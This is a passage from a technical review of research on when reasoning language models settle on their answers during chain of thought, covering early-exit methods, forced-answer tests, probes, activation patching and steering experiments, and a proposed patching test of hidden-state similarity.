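| PUMA | 94.2% | 90.0% | 72.3% | 28.2% |

Answer Convergence fails badly, and two forced answers in a row can agree long before the model has solved the problem. PUMA and DEER avoid this by requiring high confidence. Similarity seems to add a way to choose when to force a trial answer with less computation, since repeated trial answers can use more tokens than they save. On GPQA-Diamond, one Llama-based model used about four times as many tokens with DEER as it did with its full reasoning chains.

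Min and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, and the averages support that. But for each of the three models whose results they highlight, accuracy fell slightly on MATH-500 and by 0.9 to 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. Gains of one to three problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 offset these losses.

### Answers that forcing fails to extract

Wang and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Detection–Extraction Gap* that a model often has its answer before forcing can elicit it. If so, all of these estimates put commitment too late. Wang and Zhu cut chains after 10% of their tokens and compared a forced answer with eight continuations in which the model reasoned freely to the end. For Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, at least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. For GPT-OSS-120B, continuations from the same point were correct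 92% of the time and forced answers 22%.

Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% across five wordings of the forcing text, so results from a single prompt can't establish that the model lacks an answer. But even the best wording left a gap of 39 points.

A simpler explanation for that gap is that the model hadn't finished reasoning. The continuations from the 10% point averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original chains, so the model was still doing the rest of the reasoning. On the problems it could solve, its accuracy was 89.0% from the 10% point and 87.6% when it started again with no prefix. Free continuation therefore measures whether the model can solve the problem, which the first tenth of the chain barely affects.

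Wang and Zhu reply that the prefix adds little because it encodes something the model has already computed, but here they assume what the experiment would need to show. They also found that replacing 30% of the prefix's tokens with random ones lowered the rate of correct continuations by only 2.8 points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded, but it fits equally well with the prefix hardly mattering.

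Their examples favour the simpler explanation too. One problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, which is f(f(1)), a value from partway through the calculation. In another, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model replied 50 when the answer is −50. That might be an answer it held and garbled, but it might also be an unfinished calculation. (The abstract states that forcing fails on 42% of the cases where continuations succeed. The 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems, and about 59% of the ones where continuations succeeded.)

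The study better supports a different claim, that the text after a model first reaches an answer can still change that answer, sometimes for the worse. Stopping early and taking a majority vote over the continuations corrected 29 answers that Qwen3-8B had got wrong with its full chains. In all 29 cases, the full chain had first produced the correct answer and later replaced it.

### First steps on grade-school problems

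Garcia found almost no early answers in two small Qwen2.5 models. The models wrote solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia cut off each solution after every step and asked for the final answer immediately. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
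| 7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

The correct answer was available after the first step for only 3.5% and 4.1% of the problems that the models eventually solved, or about four problems per model.

The larger model did worse than the smaller one even with its full solution, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring lost some correct answers. Garcia also ran the test with prefixes of known correct solutions. Accuracy was 5% after one step, 27% after two, 53% after three, 77% after four and 99% with the complete text. The prompt could evidently draw out answers, so a failure to do so is unlikely to explain why there were so few correct answers after the first step.

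### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Models and problems | What counts as having the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Reasoning models; mathematics, logic and science that need reasoning | The largest single rise in confidence | 13–23% of the chain for Gemma, 43–68% for GPT-OSS |
| Min and colleagues | Five reasoning models | The model has reached its final answer | 48–59% of the chain |
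| Wang and Zhu | Qwen3 and GPT-OSS; MATH-500 | Most free continuations are correct | 25–48% of the chain |
| Garcia | Small Qwen2.5 models; GSM8K | A correct forced answer after one step | Under 5% of solved problems |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a model first answers D at 30% of its chain, switches to A at 50%, and returns to D for good at 70%. It first reaches its final answer at 30%, but it commits, meaning it no longer changes its answer, at 70%. The largest rise in confidence could be at either point. If the model usually solves such problems, the free-continuation test might put the answer at 10% or earlier.

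The same percentage of a chain can also represent very different amounts of reasoning. A tenth of Qwen3-32B's average MATH-500 chain is about 288 tokens, nearly as long as a whole chain from GPT-OSS-20B without mid-guesses. Garcia's first step is much less work. Percentages also depend on how much a model writes after it reaches an answer. If it takes 300 tokens to reach an answer and 100 to check it, the boundary is at 75%. With 1,200 tokens of checking, the boundary would still be 300 tokens in, but at 20% of the chain. This could explain some of the difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS. Reporting the number of tokens before the boundary, and whether the text had already stated the answer, would help to show whether it does.

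How early a forced answer is correct also depends on the model and the task. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers were often correct almost immediately on recall questions but not on hard science questions. In Liu and colleagues' study, larger models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved about 20% of grade-school problems in English with no reasoning, while Garcia's models solved 1.5%. These results are compatible if a model can answer immediately when the remaining work fits into a few forward passes. A capable model may be able to do this from the start on an easy question, but a small model usually can't on a word problem with several steps.

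### What similarity would have to predict

If similarity to the final state tracks commitment, it should jump at the commitment boundary and then level off. Overlap between the texts would produce a steadier rise. Testing for the jump requires aligning each chain at its own boundary. Afzal and colleagues instead compared states at fixed percentages of each chain, where the model has committed in some chains but not in others, so a pooled score would show a gradual rise even if each chain had a sharp jump.

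The timing would have to match as well. On the same problems, similarity should jump much earlier in Gemma's chains than in GPT-OSS's. In Garcia's small models, similarity after the first step should be no higher than controls such as the final states of other problems. Taking a high score there as a sign that the model had its answer would be wrong for more than 95% of the problems the models went on to solve.

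Mid-guesses allow a harder test, because the model is confident in an answer that it will later change. The test compares two chains for the same problem, one in a mid-guess and one that has already committed to its answer. The committed chain's state should be more similar to its own final state than the other chain's state is to its own. Both states should come from equally far into their chains, since later states tend to be more alike anyway. Scalena and colleagues sampled 16 chains per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, so their data probably contain suitable pairs. If similarity can't identify which chain has committed, it gives no more information than a count of the sentences so far.

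## Intervening on activations and text

Zahedi and colleagues' "Texas" swaps showed that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a lens can read. To test whether a model uses an early answer, an experimenter has to change the activations or the text and see whether the final answer changes.

### How patching and steering work

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose the school problem asks only for the number of juniors. A sample of 45 should include 20 of them, and a sample of 90 should include 40. An experimenter can then do the following:

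1. Run the model on the problem with a sample of 45 and store the hidden state at one token and layer.
2. Run the model on the problem with a sample of 90.
3. At the matching token and layer, replace the hidden state with the stored one.
4. Let the higher layers and later tokens run as usual, and read the answer.

If the answer changes from 40 to 20, the stored state carried information that affects the answer. That information may have been the sample size rather than the answer itself, since the model could still do the division after the patch. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the choice of altered prompt essentially defines what a patching experiment tests.

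Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + αw

The vector w is often the average state before a "yes" answer minus the average state before a "no" answer, and α sets the strength of the intervention.

Either method can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. A patched state may contradict the text around it, and a large α can stop the model from writing sensible sentences. The answer may then change only because the computation has broken down, so experimenters compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same size.

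An intervention can also inject an answer that the model didn't have. Pushing the activations far enough towards "yes" will produce "yes" even to a question the model has barely processed. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model had settled on "yes" before the push. Text interventions have a similar problem. Mehta and Datta's instruction to commit to a strategy, for example, also changed what the model wrote next.

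A patch that has no effect isn't conclusive either, because the information may already have reached later tokens through lower layers. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), models looked up linked facts about invented words, and the patches came from a prompt with one fact changed. Their effect was largest in early and middle layers and had disappeared by layer 20 in a 36-layer model.

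### When arithmetic answers appear

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (EACL 2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues combined probes with patching in a controlled study of arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Given three worked examples, the models wrote out the equations one at a time until they reached A = 6, and they solved nearly every problem.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each token, layer and variable to predict the variable's value. An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of probe but reached a different conclusion. The table shows the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

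| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Before the chain, earlier version | Before the chain, EACL version | During the chain, EACL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 99.6% | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8% | 50.6% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | B | 2 | 49.0% | 22.6% | 100% |
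| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 3 | 25.1% | 18.1% | 100% |

In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step sums while reading the question. In the EACL version, probes couldn't reliably read any value that required a calculation until the model was writing its chain. The result probably reversed because the EACL version kept the sums in the test problems out of the probes' training data. There are only about a hundred different sums and differences of single digits, so the earlier probes could have learned that the state for "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the model hadn't added anything.

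The new figures of around 50% for one-step sums are still well above guessing, so the question's hidden states may contain a partial result. But the probes usually became accurate only a few tokens before the model wrote the value. The pattern was similar in all nine models tested. In a different set of problems, the probes never reliably read one distractor, a value the model didn't need.

Kudo and colleagues then patched hidden states between problems with different answers, one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the rest of the written chain fixed and checked whether the model gave the other problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the chain could produce that answer, while patching the question had little effect. The model relied mostly on the most recent equation containing the information it needed. For instance, to write "B = 5", it used the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in its own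 chain rather than the original in the question. Some other model families showed a weak dependence on the question.

When the chain is fixed, the question can't influence the answer through the text. The earlier version also tested this route, by patching the states where the sum ends in the question. The patch changed the final answer in 100% of cases when the model wrote a new chain, and in none when it had to keep the old one. This shows that whatever the model took from those states reached the answer through the written steps. But the patch may have carried the numbers being added rather than their sum, so the result doesn't show that the model had calculated B.

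These problems favor the finding because the model learns from the worked examples to copy out every equation before solving it. Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to this controlled setting and acknowledge that the pattern may differ for questions that need no written reasoning.

### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched hidden states between two runs of the same question. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the number. The researchers copied a single hidden state from the chain of thought into the last token of the number-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They did this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers.

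Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch made the direct run produce the correct answer, including many where the original chain had ended in a wrong answer. Qwen solved 89.2% with a chain and 19.8% without one, and at least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.7%.

No one could obtain the 99.5% accuracy in practice. A Llama chain on these problems has about 180 tokens, which makes nearly 2,900 patches per problem, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell which of them worked. A fairer measure uses the same relative position and layer for every problem. Patching at the best such position and layer solved 71% to 80% of the problems, depending on the length allowed for the model's reply. That is a large improvement on 8.7%, but still below the accuracy of the ordinary chain.

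The table shows how often individual patches succeeded.

| Where the patched state came from | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Numbers going into a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |
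| Results of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |

Patches of states from calculated results and from the end of the chain did worse than patches from verbs and early tokens, though they should have done best if the patches worked by carrying a finished answer. The patches seem to have helped by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Llama was correct 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it replied with just an answer, hardly better than the 8.7% it got without any patch.

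In one problem, Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. Llama's original chain didn't account for there being three cats and gave 6 days. After a patch from the word "need", near the start of that chain, the model wrote a new solution that included all three cats and got 2 days. The patch seems to have started a second attempt at the problem, so the correct answer needn't have been in the original chain's hidden states.

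Mehrafarin and colleagues refer more cautiously to "task-solving information", which could include a plan or just a readiness to reason in steps. They also replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% still worked. So the content of the state matters, but this control can't separate an answer from a general tendency to write out steps, because a random vector is unlikely to make a model start reasoning. There are signs of answers late in the chain, where replies without reasoning were correct 15.3% of the time.

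A state from another problem's chain would be a better control, because it could encourage reasoning without carrying the right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tested this control on 32 simple word problems with a very small Qwen model. It patched the outputs of attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention. Patching many heads together moved a direct-answer run towards the behaviour of a chain-of-thought run. Patches from a different problem had a weaker but still meaningful effect, and random activations didn't have the same effect. This suggests that at least part of what such patches transfer is not specific to the problem.

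### Similar states with opposite effects

A follow-up study shows that cosine similarity can be a poor indicator of a state's effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, repeated the patching on 25 tasks. They sorted the states in each chain by whether patching them in had produced the right answer, and averaged each group. They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along one of these averages, without changing its length.

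| Direction of the last state in the direct prompt | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Average of the question's successful states | 80% | 82% |
| Average of the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Successful average minus half the failed average | 85% | 86% |
| One direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

In Llama, the successful and failed averages for the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the successful averages of two different questions in the same task. Yet the successful average raised accuracy to 80%, while the failed one cut it to 9%. By this measure, a state that leads to the right answer is more similar to a failing state from its own chain than to a successful state from another question. The comparison comes from a late layer, where one might expect whole-state similarity to best reflect the coming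 answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that, for most questions, the direct prompt's representation space contains a direction that leads to the correct answer. But this doesn't mean the model had found the answer, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which states to average. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the successful states are the ones that made the model output "true", and their average may simply push it to output "true" again. On one such task, the rotated Llama wrote only three tokens per question.

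This explanation fits the arithmetic tasks less well, because the model still wrote out some steps. On GSM8K, Llama used 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 for a normal chain. Still, a separate model trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone didn't improve accuracy. It would help to repeat the experiment with states that lead to one particular wrong answer. If those directions produced the wrong answer just as reliably, the method would be injecting an answer rather than finding one.

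### Answers available before any reasoning

Some answers seem to be present before the chain starts. Cox and colleagues tested their five small models on three yes-or-no tasks besides Anachronisms. Their probe uses the difference between the average "yes" and "no" states just before the model starts reasoning, and scores a new state by its cosine with that difference. Cosine can work well here because the difference vector isolates the answer, which comparing two whole states doesn't do.

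On every task, they also removed the chain or made it misleading. The table gives the range over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence about sport plausible?) | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
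| Logical Deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes were weakest on Logical Deduction, where a chain of thought also tended to help most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Yet for two of the Qwen models, removing the chain changed none of the 50 answers tested, even though their probes scored only about 0.7. Those models could probably work out the answer in the few tokens before they had to give it.

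To test whether the decoded direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. As a baseline, they added random vectors of the same size, orthogonal to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped answers more often in every case, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models. The random directions also flipped a fair number of answers, but their flip rate levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the model were guessing.

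After a flip, the written reasoning sometimes included a false premise that supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. For example, a model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi wrote after the flip that he was a basketball player. At other times, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. One steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then judged "limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.

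The invented premises are some evidence that steering can work through the reasoning, since the model has to produce falsehoods that fit together. But when a language model judged a random sample of 200 flipped answers, it found 47 with false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. It rated the other five as sound, presumably by mistake. The 108 cases, more than half of the sample, look more like general breakdown, which became more common as the steering grew stronger.

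The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have influenced the answer token directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. They don't claim that steering changes an answer the model had already committed to.

Their results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe still scored above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but steering had a negligible effect compared with the random baseline. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The result could also mean that this kind of steering doesn't work well on them.

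### Knowing the answer and still deriving it

A model can have an answer before its chain starts and still rely on the chain. Suppose Llama already has 20 for the number of juniors, then writes "400 ÷ 20 = 20" and copies the result. Removing the chain wouldn't change the answer, but altering it might. If an experimenter changes the line to "400 ÷ 20 = 25", Llama will answer 25 if it relies on the chain and 20 if it ignores it.

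The models mostly relied on their derivations for Anachronisms. Social Chemistry comes closer to a case of models ignoring their derivations, because neither removing nor falsifying the chain changed most answers. Even there, a misleading chain changed up to 38% of answers. Keeping the original answer also doesn't prove that a model ignored the text, since it may have noticed the mistake in the altered reasoning and rejected it.

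In a related test, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers before and after the commitment boundary, but this alone can't show whether the model already had an answer before it wrote those numbers. Changing the text and the early activations separately can show which one the answer follows. In an earlier arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues, the answer followed the text whenever the text and activations conflicted.

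### A direct test of the similarity inference

No published study seems to have selected early states for their similarity to the final state and then patched them to see whether the answer changes accordingly, although a search could easily have missed one. The school problem shows how such a test could work.

The experimenter would use three versions of the problem, each asking only for the number of juniors:

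- The original has 400 juniors out of 900 students and a sample of 45, so the answer is 20. It supplies the early state that resembles its own final state.
- The control raises the sample to 90, so the answer is 40. It supplies a matched state from a nearly identical question.
- The recipient has 300 juniors out of 900 students and a sample of 180, so the answer is 60. The experimenter patches the other two states into this run, one at a time, and immediately asks for the answer.

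When Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama at 30% of its response, it hadn't yet worked out a number. So the same opening text could follow all three questions, and the states would then come from the same words at the same position. The recipient's reply would indicate what information the patched state carried.

| What the model uses from the patched state | Reply after a patch from the original | Reply after a patch from the control |
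|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Only the sample size | 15 | 30 |
| Only the number of juniors | 80 | 80 |
| The answer, or both numbers | 20 | 40 |

If the model replied 20 after the original patch and 40 after the control patch, that would show that its answer follows the patched state. But the state might contain only the two numbers needed to compute the answer. Patching at later layers leaves the model fewer layers in which to compute the answer, so an effect that persists there would suggest that the state already contained it. If the patch is too late, however, it may no longer affect the tokens that produce the reply.

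One problem can't test the inference, because its early state might have both high similarity and the answer by coincidence. Over many problems, the experimenter could measure

transfer = P(original's answer | original's state) − P(original's answer | control's state)

where each probability is for the recipient's reply after a patch from that state. If similarity to the final state shows that a model has its answer, transfer should be higher for early states with high similarity than for those with low similarity. The comparison should use states from equally far into their chains and problems of similar difficulty. If transfer is no higher for the more similar states, the score isn't detecting an answer that the model can use.

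The experiment should first patch in the final state of the original chain. If that doesn't produce 20, the method can't detect a finished answer, and a failure with the early state means little. Patching a single token may also be too little, since Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes mostly failed on DeepSeek-R1. Patching all the reasoning tokens up to the cut, but not the question's tokens, would address this.
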